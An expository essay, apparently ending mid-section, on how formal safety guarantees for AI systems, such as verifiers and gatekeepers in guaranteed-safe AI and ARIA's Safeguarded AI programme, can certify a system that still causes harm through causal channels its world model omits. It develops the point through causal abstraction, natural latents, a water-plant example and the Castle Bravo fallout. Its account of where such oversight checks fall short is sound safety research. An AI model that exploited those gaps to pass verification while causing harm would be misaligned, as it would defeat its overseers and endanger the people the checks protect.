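# Catastrophe through causal channels that a formal world model leaves out

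## What a safety guarantee relative to a world model says

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will never cause a defined kind of harm, or will cause it only with a small probability. Engineers already produce such arguments for aircraft controllers and small operating-system kernels. A theorem is about a mathematical description of the world, so its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as that description is adequate.

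An *omitted channel* is a causal path from a system's actions to harm that exists in reality but not in the world model. A system with a valid safety proof can still cause harm through such a channel, including harm large enough to be a catastrophe.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how guarantees of this kind might work for advanced AI, using three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the possible states of the world and how actions change them. A state gives a value to every variable in the model (the tank is full, the valve is open). The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, from the current state and an action. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's vocabulary, of which outcomes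 are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. The *verifier* takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives a typical specification. It sets an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A specification like this requires the world model to predict both what follows from the controller's actions and what would have happened without them.

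Without a world model, a verifier can only establish relations between a system's inputs and outputs, for example that a tiny change to an image never changes the label a classifier gives it. Harm mostly happens in the outcomes those outputs cause. How much of the world the model must cover depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for little more than constraints on the programs' inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, they want the model to include other road users, the weather, the time of day, the car's own components, and people's preferences.

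The guarantee can be stronger or weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, where there is no quantitative guarantee, to 10, where there is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure and a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. (Specifications have a scale too, from 0 for none to 7 for one that encodes everything people might want in every context.) A short, simple program can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. People still have to trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026.

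### The premise that no verifier checks

Write $H$ for the harmful outcome, $\pi$ for the AI system's way of acting and $\epsilon$ for the highest probability of harm that the specification allows. Let $M$ be the world model and $W$ the real world. The verifier proves

$$P_M(H \mid \pi) \le \epsilon.$$

The proof shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most $\epsilon$, or $P_M(H \mid \pi) \le \epsilon$. People who live near the system care about the same bound in the world, $P_W(H \mid \pi) \le \epsilon$. Applying the proof to the world requires a further premise, such as $P_W(H \mid \pi) \le P_M(H \mid \pi)$, which means that the model does not understate the probability of harm. The proof does not support this premise.

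The paper defines a guaranteed safe system by three criteria, the last of which contains the premise. First, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Second, the verifier should provide its guarantee with respect to the world model. Third, the world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximating model allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more, so a proof that covers every possibility in the model also covers the real ones.

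A computer can check whether a system meets the second criterion, but it cannot check the third in the same way, because the third compares the model with the world and the definition supplies no test for it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. The modeller may therefore leave out details that have no bearing on harm, but must already know which details those are to do so safely.

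The paper gives several replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. A world model can include uncertainty about itself. An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would prove that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Every safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

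The last reply is correct about written assumptions, which a regulator can read and dispute. An omitted channel is an unwritten assumption. A variable or an arrow is missing from the model, so the regulator has no line to dispute. The reply about dangerous plans covers less than it first seems to, because it applies only to harm that a capable system causes on purpose, using its own accurate model. It does not show that the verifier has that model, and it does not cover accidents, which can happen even when nobody has an accurate model.

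Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: machine learning yields a generator of probabilistic causal models, and developers test whether it gives enough credence to specific models that humans made.
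- Level 3: human experts fully audit one or more probabilistic causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- Level 4: there is a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction (a coarser description that loses none of the possible behaviour) of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

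A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the society around it. The risk of omitting a causal channel differs by level. The Level 2 test compares the machine's models with human ones, so it can miss any channel that both lack. The Level 3 audit is only as good as the auditors' knowledge of causes. Level 5 omits no channels because it excludes no possible world, but very few useful claims about physical harm are true in every possible world.

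Level 1 is closest to what machine-learning researchers usually mean by "world model", a network trained to predict how its surroundings will evolve. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes this aim from safety assurance. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but a safety engineer has to know how worsening visibility or a degrading sensor changes the risk, which is a causal question. The difference matters for omissions because a model can predict very well in the conditions that produced its data and still lack a causal path that a new action opens.

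### From all causal pathways to declared threat models

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, the largest attempt named here to put the three-part scheme into practice. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and lets that agent operate only within agreed limits. The programme's thesis set out an engineering goal close to the third criterion, in which human experts and AI assistants would together write mathematical models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm". The candidate tasks included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, and the programme planned to work at world-model levels 2 to 4.

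By late November 2025, ARIA had stopped the part of the programme that would have spent £18m on machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then still the director, gave the reason in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive by default. The £18m went to an open-source toolkit for writing formal models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In her thesis, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, makes cybersecurity the first application, and plans for the programme to end in late 2027. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a total budget of £59m, including £22m for eight cybersecurity projects.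 ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes.

Ammann's thesis omits the sentence about all causal pathways, but some of the ambition behind it remains in the programme's theoretical work. The list of funded teams, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still gives their goal as a language in which one can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains.

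The change moves the programme into a domain where completeness is easier to argue for, though ARIA does not say it made the change because complete world models proved too hard. The call for proposals of May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covers only attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, and argues that the possible attacks of this kind are bounded and can in principle be fully described. It excludes social engineering and physical side channels. ARIA warns that even within this scope, a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attack paths. Its remedy is a separate team of attackers, who have one week in each eight-week cycle to try to break a system that the builders had six weeks to write and verify.

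### Probability and Knightian uncertainty

A world model can represent uncertainty in two ways. If an urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, the chance of drawing black is 0.5. If an urn holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture, a Bayesian reasoner spreads probability over the possible mixtures. If nothing favours either colour, the reasoner also arrives at a 0.5 chance of drawing black on a single draw.

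*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the reasoner assigns no single probability. For the second urn, such a reasoner treats every mixture as possible, so the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and asserts only what is true for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this second treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The world model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them. Each behaviour may itself be random, so one model can include both kinds of uncertainty, and Dalrymple wanted a single mathematical framework for both.

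Under Knightian uncertainty, a modeller does not have to assign a single probability to each possibility, but still has to list the possibilities. For example, a modeller who considers every mixture of black and white balls in the second urn has still not considered that it might contain a red one.

### The water plant

Suppose a water plant has to choose between disinfectant A, which it has used for a long time, and disinfectant B, which is new. Either can leave chemical by-products in the water that make people ill at high concentrations. According to the plant's world model, the yearly chance of high by-product concentrations is 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B. The safety specification allows a yearly chance of harm of at most 0.01, so the verifier rejects A and certifies B.

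In reality, B also reacts with the town's old pipes and releases lead in any given year with probability 0.3, independently of the by-products. A never does. A year counts as harmful if by-products are high or lead gets into the water. Under B, the probability that neither happens is 0.999 × 0.7 = 0.6993, so the true chance of harm in a year is 1 − 0.6993 = 0.3007.

| Disinfectant | Chance of harm in the model | Verdict at a limit of 0.01 | True chance of harm |
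|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | rejected | 0.02 |
| B | 0.001 | certified | 0.3007 |

B exceeds the limit about thirtyfold and is about fifteen times as dangerous as A, the disinfectant it replaces. A plant that had no verifier and kept using A would have done better. Yet the verifier made no mistake, and both by-product figures in the model are true. The certificate even rates fairly well on the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues. Experts may have audited the model, which would put it at Level 3, and anybody can read the proof, which is the comparison 0.001 ≤ 0.01. More records from the years under A would not have helped, because there was no lead to record in those years.

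Knightian uncertainty about by-products would not have helped either. If the engineers had allowed any chance from 0 to 0.01 for B instead of giving a single figure, the verifier would still have certified B, because the worst case in that range just meets the limit.

The lead can be absent from the model in two ways. In the first, the model's states record only the level of by-products, not lead or illness. A year with poisoned water and a year with clean water are then the same state if by-products are low in both. This is a *missing variable*, meaning that the model's states cannot represent the difference between the harmful and the harmless outcome. The specification can refer only to what the model represents, so even if the plant's engineers care about illness, the most they can specify is a limit on by-products.

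In the other version, the model has a variable for illness, and high by-products are its only cause in the model. The specification can now state what people care about, a yearly chance of illness of at most 0.01. The error is instead in the dynamics, which give illness under B a chance of 0.001 when the true figure is 0.3007. This is a *missing route*, meaning that the model contains the harmed variable but omits one of the causal paths to it.

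Both omissions differ from a wrong estimate. If the model had an arrow from B to lead but gave it too low a probability, an auditor could find that estimate and dispute it. A bad certificate can also come from the specification rather than the world model, as when the model tracks lead correctly but the specification sets no limit on it.

The missing route is also easier to discover than the missing variable, because it makes the model wrong about something it contains. The model predicts illness under B in one year in a thousand, but illness actually occurs in about three years out of ten, so the town could discover the error from its medical records fairly soon, though only after people had fallen ill. With the missing variable, the plant could measure by-products year after year and find them high about as rarely as the model predicts, while lead kept accumulating in the people who drank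 the water.

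## How an abstraction inherits what its model leaves out

A model that tracked every molecule in the water plant would contain the lead, but nobody could compute with it. Engineers use an *abstraction*, a map that groups detailed states into coarser ones so that a proof can use the coarse states alone. For example, "by-products are low" is one coarse state that covers a huge number of molecular arrangements. Researchers in several fields have worked out conditions under which such a grouping is trustworthy. Most of these conditions compare the coarse description with a more detailed one, so a grouping can meet them even if the detailed description itself leaves out the harm.

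### Merged states get the same verdict

Write $X$ for the set of detailed states, $A$ for the set of coarse states and $\alpha$ for the map from $X$ to $A$. A specification on coarse states is a function $\varphi$ that returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for each member of $A$. The verdict on a detailed state $x$ is therefore $\varphi(\alpha(x))$. Now take two detailed states $x$ and $x'$ with $\alpha(x) = \alpha(x')$. Then

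$$\varphi(\alpha(x)) = \varphi(\alpha(x')),$$

because a function always returns the same output for the same input.

The proof assumes nothing about $\varphi$, so it does not help to use a richer specification language or to deliberate longer about what the specification should require.

Most safety specifications limit probabilities over time, and the argument extends to them. Coarsening each state in a history gives a coarse history. The probability of a set of coarse histories is the total probability of the detailed histories that map into it. If two ways of acting give every set of coarse histories the same probability, they either both satisfy or both violate any limit on those probabilities.

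In the version of the water plant example with the missing variable, the model's states record only by-products. A hypothetical alternative to disinfectant B produces the same by-products but does not affect the pipes.

| By-products | Lead | Coarse state | Probability under B | Probability under the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | no | low | 0.6993 | 0.999 |
| low | yes | low | 0.2997 | 0 |
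| high | no | high | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| high | yes | high | 0.0003 | 0 |

In both columns the coarse state "low" has probability 0.999 and "high" has probability 0.001, so no specification about by-products can reject B and accept the twin. Yet B harms people with probability 0.3007 a year, and the twin with probability 0.001. If the engineers tightened the limit from 0.01 to 0.0005, they would reject both. They could also write "never use B", since the choice of disinfectant is an action in the model. That rule would protect the town, but nothing in the model would justify it. The engineers would need to hear from somebody who knows about the pipes, or have a general suspicion of new chemicals.

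The plant's engineers chose their own grouping, but a machine-learning system forms one during training and may merge states that could have been distinguished using its data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, distinguishes information that is sufficient for a task from information that is sufficient for safety. A learned model compresses its observations into an internal state, and two histories that are equivalent for predicting reward can still differ in a fact that the controller needs to act safely. One of the survey's examples is MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing what it observes. That is harmless in chess, where only the result of the game matters. But if a plant controller with a similar design were trained to hit by-product targets cheaply, its training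 would not reward it for distinguishing leaded water from clean water, even if one of its inputs came from a lead sensor.

### Soundness is relative to the detailed dynamics

An engineer might try to prove that the coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this at Level 4 of their scale, where the world model must be a sound abstraction of physical laws. Their definition has three ingredients. The detailed dynamics $f : X \to \Delta X$ take a state to a probability distribution over next states. The coarse dynamics $g : A \to \Delta A$ do the same for coarse states. A relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}A$ links each detailed state to the set of coarse states that may describe it. The abstraction is sound if

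$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed system moves one step and the engineer then coarsens the result. On the right, the engineer coarsens first and the coarse model moves one step. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side allows everything that the left side can produce. That makes the coarse model an overapproximation of the detailed one, so a proof that it never reaches a bad coarse state carries over.

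Suppose first that the plant's engineers somehow have the true dynamics, lead included, and check the model that records only by-products against them. The model passes, because by-products are high with probability 0.001 both in reality and in the model, and lead has no influence on them. A sound abstraction of the true dynamics therefore certifies B. Dalrymple and colleagues separately require that the states be fine-grained enough to express the specifications "we are interested in", but this helps only once somebody is interested in lead.

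In the version with the missing route, the coarse states are "ill" and "well". A check against the true dynamics correctly fails, because they give illness under B a probability of 0.3007 and the coarse model gives it 0.001. But nobody has the true dynamics in a computer, so the engineers have to run the check against their most detailed model. If that model describes the chemistry of by-products in molecular detail but contains no pipes, it also gives illness a probability of 0.001, and the coarse model passes.

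One candidate for the detailed model is physics itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those domains. But they concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Similarly, physical laws don't determine what pipes a town laid under its streets a century ago, so someone has to go and find out.

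### Causal abstraction and the list of interventions

A safety specification is about what an action would cause, so a coarse model has to get the effects of *interventions* right. In a structural equation model, each variable has an equation that computes it from other variables and noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values, such as "disinfectant = B". Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attach to each model a list $\mathcal{I}$ of the interventions that it covers. They count the coarse model $Y$ as an *exact transformation* of the detailed model $X$ if there is a map $\tau$ on states and a map $\omega$ on interventions such that

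$$\tau\left(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\right) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{I}.$$

In other words, intervening on the detailed model and then coarsening gives the same probabilities as making the matching intervention on the coarse model. The map $\omega$ must also send at least one detailed intervention to each coarse intervention. It must preserve order too, so if one detailed intervention extends another, the coarse counterpart of the first must extend that of the second.

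A case from medicine illustrates a bad merge. Researchers once treated total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues report, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it. No exact model can have total cholesterol as the cause. The contradiction came to light because the trials recorded heart disease.

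Whether a model is exact depends on the list of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the transformations in their own worked examples would stop being exact if the lists were longer. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), a review of the competing definitions, also describes their consistency condition as relative to a set of interventions of interest. At the water plant, the model in which by-products are the only cause of illness is exact if "use A" is the only intervention on the list, because the probability of illness under "use A" is 0.02 both in the model and in reality. If "use B" is added, the model is no longer exact, because the probability of illness under "use B" is 0.001 in the model and 0.3007 in reality.

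*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are too permissive, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide an important difference between two models. Suppose the plant's detailed model does have an equation for lead, but the modellers assign probability 1 to the town having plastic pipes. The lead equation then has no effect, and the by-products-only model counts as an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to match for every choice of probabilities for such background conditions. They also object that modellers can choose $\omega$ to mask differences between interventions, so they derive $\omega$ from $\tau$.

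In their voting example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can air either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. It works as long as the advertisements are the only interventions. Bribing voter number 3 is not on that short list, and no coarse intervention clearly corresponds to it, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters.

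The list of allowed interventions can be short for good reason. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) explains that some detailed interventions set a coarse variable only partly, as the bribe does, and that some coarse interventions may have no meaning at all. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. Leaving such cases off the list makes abstraction possible. This is awkward for safety, because a specification for a capable AI system should cover everything the system might do, but each addition to the list makes an exact coarse model harder to find.

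Beckers and Halpern's *strong abstraction* allows all potential interventions on the coarse model. A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, also sorts the detailed variables into clusters, one for each coarse variable, plus a leftover cluster that the coarse model drops. The leftover cluster gives an auditor a list of what the abstraction omits. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so an auditor cannot count on having such a list. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) considers all possible interventions rather than a restricted set, but these are still only the interventions that the detailed model can express. If that model has no variable for lead, no intervention on it sets the lead level, and the leftover cluster does not contain lead either. Rubenstein and colleagues accept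 that there is no correct model at the bottom of the hierarchy.

### Natural latents and agreement between observers

In the definitions so far, a person or a training process picks the coarse variables. John Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions* starts from the idea that the environment may largely determine them, so that many kinds of mind in the same environment arrive at the same summaries. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short introduction to this research, gives a reason to hope this is true. People state their values in human concepts, and an AI system needs sufficiently precise versions of those concepts to respect those values. If the environment largely determines the concepts, getting them into the system should be easier.

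Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. Take two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas. A *latent* is an unobserved variable $\Lambda$ that a model uses to explain them. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent of each other.
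- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone.

For a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both. Either chunk reveals it, and beyond it neither chunk has anything to tell about the other.

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so each condition has an error term, in bits:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(X_1,X_2,\Lambda)\,\|\,P(\Lambda)P(X_1\mid\Lambda)P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\big) \le \epsilon_{med}, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{red}.$$

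The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The conditional entropy $H$ measures how much uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remains once $X_i$ is known.

By the central theorem, if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ with error $\epsilon_{med}$, and some variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them with error $\epsilon_{red}$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$ to within $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits. This is because whatever $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through $\Lambda$, and they have all of $\Lambda'$ in common. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch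 almost always has the same majority, and $\epsilon_{red}$ is 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

Suppose two observers assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The first observer can guarantee that her latent is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if hers is natural. This result about translation is strong because observers who agree on every prediction could otherwise use entirely different internal concepts.

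Observers who leave out the same thing can still agree with each other. Suppose a human laboratory and an AI system both monitor by-products at the north and south ends of the water town. They make the same predictions, and each has a latent for the town's by-product level, which can be inferred from measurements at either end. The theorem guarantees that they can translate between their latents. But neither measures lead, so their agreement is no evidence about whether the water contains it. If both had also tested for lead, the lead level might well have been a natural latent too, since high lead at one end of town would go with high lead at the other. The gap comes from the choice of observations, which the theorem takes as given. A match in the Level 2 test of Dalrymple and colleagues is therefore good evidence only that human and machine models describe the measured part of the world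 in compatible terms.

The redundancy condition also excludes information found in only one part of a system. If a fault shows up in only one sealed vessel, the rest of the plant does not determine whether it has occurred, so the fault cannot be part of a natural latent across the plant.

### An excellent average fit can miss the worst outcome

Both error terms are averages that weight each outcome by its probability, and a very improbable outcome hardly moves an average. Suppose that a plan leads to catastrophe with true probability $p = 10^{-6}$, one in a million, and that a model gives it probability $q = 2^{-40}$, about one in 1.1 trillion. The catastrophe adds

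$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} = 10^{-6} \times (40 - 19.93) \approx 0.00002 \text{ bits}$$

to the KL divergence between the truth and the model. That is about three thousand times smaller than the 0.058 bits in the coin example. The model nevertheless understates the catastrophe about a millionfold. If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people, the true probability implies 8,000 expected deaths, while the model's implies fewer than one.

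Ordinary data will not reveal the error before a catastrophe, because each trial without one is very slightly more probable under the wrong model and so counts in that model's favour. The catastrophe itself provides the evidence against the model, about 20 bits.

The redundancy term has the same weakness. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" one time in a million has an entropy of only about 0.00002 bits, and learning about something else cannot, on average, increase that uncertainty. Any latent, even a constant, therefore "determines" whether the catastrophe has happened to within 0.00002 bits. With a tolerance of 0.12 bits, the theorem guarantees nothing useful about such an event. A small error term is therefore not a safety margin, though this is no flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's work as a theory of translation.

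If a model gave the catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence would be infinite, so in principle the measure registers a complete omission. But in practice, people estimate the divergence from data that contain no catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is not among the observed variables, the sum has no term for it.

Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a better average prediction metric automatically yields a safer controller. They propose a test that returns 1 if even one safety-relevant relation among the candidate plans, such as which plans are permissible or which is safest, differs between a model and a reference model, and 0 otherwise. For the water plant, the test returns 1 if the reference model includes lead, because B goes from permissible to forbidden, and 0 if the reference model also leaves lead out.

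### Naming an outcome when the route is unknown

The indistinguishability proof applies only where the model merges harm with safety, and there is a good argument that a model need not do this for the very worst outcomes. If some unforeseen mechanism killed a tenth of a country's population, the deaths would show in hospital admissions, school registers, tax receipts, electricity demand and phone traffic. Somebody with only one of these records, from only one region, could tell that something terrible had happened. Mass death therefore comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. If an engineer included the number of living people among the model's variables, that number would reflect deaths from lead, from a pathogen or from a process that no scientist has yet described, so she could write a specification about the outcome without knowing what might cause it.

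The translation theorem strengthens this argument. Since a natural latent is a function of any other observer's mediating latent, an AI system with very alien concepts would still carry the information about mass death, and people could in principle locate it. They could then read off the probability that the AI's model assigns to mass death under a proposed plan, including through routes that people don't know about. Wentworth and Lorell argue similarly that scientific concepts that are natural latents should survive into future theories, provided that the old theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world.

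This is convincing as an argument about naming outcomes, but it leaves the model with a missing causal route instead of a missing variable. The missing route was enough for the verifier to certify B in the second version of the water plant.

Borrowing the AI's model might supply the right probability, but the theorem guarantees a translation only if the two observers assign the same probabilities to the observations. If the AI's model predicts deaths under a plan and the human model does not, they assign different probabilities to what the hospital records will contain under that plan, and the guarantee no longer applies. The two models may still agree about everything recorded so far, including the many mass deaths from wars and plagues. It is unclear whether a translation established on those records would hold for a plan without precedent.

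### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which Dalrymple published as davidad, makes a more specific proposal about which outcomes to name. (He later marked the draft as largely outdated by his ARIA thesis.) Its *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions, concerns features of finite trajectories, meaning limited stretches of history in a world model. Each feature takes values from minus infinity up to 0, and 0 is the best score. The hypothesis is that there is a set of such features, simple enough for people to understand, for which people can be reasonably confident that humanity's survival is highly probable if all the features are near 0, and that technology within scientific reach can, with high probability, hold them at 0.

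The features need not capture everything that people value. Dalrymple is looking for a property $Q$ that implies not killing everyone and is implied by all the principles that humanity would endorse on full reflection. The gap between those two extremes is wide, and $Q$ could lie anywhere in it. He has compared this with protecting people's hearing, which requires keeping the sound level below 80 decibels but doesn't require understanding music.

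His optimism came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on *boundaries*, the interfaces that separate a living thing or an organisation from its surroundings. One formal version is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside statistically independent. A specification could forbid an AI system from violating such boundaries. This would cover violence and pandemics but would not require the system to cure cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

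Boundary rules handle unknown routes better than most specifications do. A poison, a bullet, a dose of radiation and lead in drinking water all have to enter the body, so a single rule about crossings can cover them all. But the features are defined on trajectories *in the world model*, so the indistinguishability proof applies to them. A boundary rule can exclude B only if the model's states distinguish leaded water from clean water. If the model lacks a path into the body, its equations can screen off the inside even though the real path bypasses the modelled boundary. The decibel rule has a similar limit, since it covers every kind of music but not the antibiotics that can destroy a patient's hearing without any noise.

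The draft leaves this part to a companion hypothesis, the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which holds that people can train a world model that they fully understand and that captures enough of the critical dynamics accurately enough. davidad expected that if any of the plan's hypotheses failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. For omitted channels, that expectation is the weakest part of the plan. Some of the AI services in the draft would search for trajectories that the formal model allows but that people would find very surprising, and others for trajectories that satisfy the stated requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. These searches can expose a model that allows absurdities or a specification that demands too little. At the water plant, they would find strange histories of by-product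 levels, but none would include lead, which the model leaves out. The draft also replaces the single world model with a convex set of models, and a commenter on the draft hopes that some model in the set will register whatever harm a system tries to hide. This requires at least one model to have a state in which the harm is visible.

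## Physical effects outside the model

Engineers trust a model because they have compared its predictions with measurements, and they can only measure conditions that have already occurred. A new action may create conditions in which a neglected effect matters. Suppose a model predicts that a quantity equals $x$, but the true value is $x + 0.001x^2$. In a test at $x = 1$, the model is off by a tenth of a percent, too small an error for many instruments to detect. At $x = 1{,}000$, the true value is 2,000, twice the prediction.

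Better instruments don't always help. If a condition stays the same throughout the tests, nobody can learn from them what would happen without it. For example, a water plant that has only used disinfectant A has no records of how its pipes behave with any other disinfectant.

The 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo was much larger than most earlier explosions. When Washington, DC changed its water disinfectant around 2000, it removed a condition that had been constant for decades. In both cases, a physical process that the planners' calculations left out harmed people.

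### Castle Bravo and the lithium story

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was roughly two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the device, and its short account, *66 years ago*, gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and an actual yield of 15. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons.

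The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. The fuel was lithium deuteride, and about 40 percent of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6. When a neutron splits a lithium-6 nucleus, it produces tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers supposedly treated the rest of the lithium, mostly lithium-7, as inert, although fast neutrons can make tritium from that too. If so, their model included the yield but left out a reaction that contributed to it.

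However, Bates and Chadwick call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), a history of the relevant measurements. The lithium story is therefore a poor basis for any general lesson about omitted physics.

It also doesn't explain why the test harmed people. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on the records of the task force that ran the test, shows that the planners had allowed for a yield of 15 megatons, so their range included the actual yield. The designers had calculated this figure as an upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and sent it to the task force's scientific leaders eleven days before the test. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. One of its leaders, William Ogle,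 based the distances for aircraft on an even larger yield. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, so they had a stake in the subject, but they cite the messages.

### How the fallout reached the islands

The important error was in the fallout model. To predict where fallout would land, the planners needed to know where the radioactive debris would be once the mushroom cloud had formed. They expected the cloud to rise to almost 100,000 feet, well into the stratosphere. They assumed that debris at that height would stay up for a long time, like the volcanic dust from Krakatoa, and would be thinly spread and only weakly radioactive by the time it came down. They therefore modelled the source of local fallout as a cylinder 15 miles across, reaching from the ground to the base of the stratosphere.

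They had some evidence for this. In 1952, the Mike test released 10.4 megatons at the surface of a nearby atoll and left only traces of fallout outside the closed area around it. Surveyors could account for only about 5 percent of its debris, and the rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. But a lot of debris can fall into the open ocean without anybody noticing. Scientists first mapped fallout across a large area of sea two months after Bravo, following a later test in the same series.

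Navy scientists also predicted fallout by scaling up the pattern from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada to the yields of the planned devices. After the test, they repeated this with Bravo's actual yield, more than 13,000 times that of the Nevada explosion. Neither of the resulting maps showed dangerous fallout on the inhabited atolls. The planners had placed little confidence in such scaling, partly because the Nevada explosion took place on dry desert soil and Bravo would take place on wet coral.

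The planners added safety margins to their own model:

| Quantity | Earlier practice | Used for Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of significant fallout | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particle considered | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres |
| Widening on each side of the danger zone | 10 degrees | 15 degrees |

The change in particle size alone doubled the area of the danger zone. Each margin gave a more conservative value to a quantity already in the model, but none of them added debris from the stratosphere to the model.

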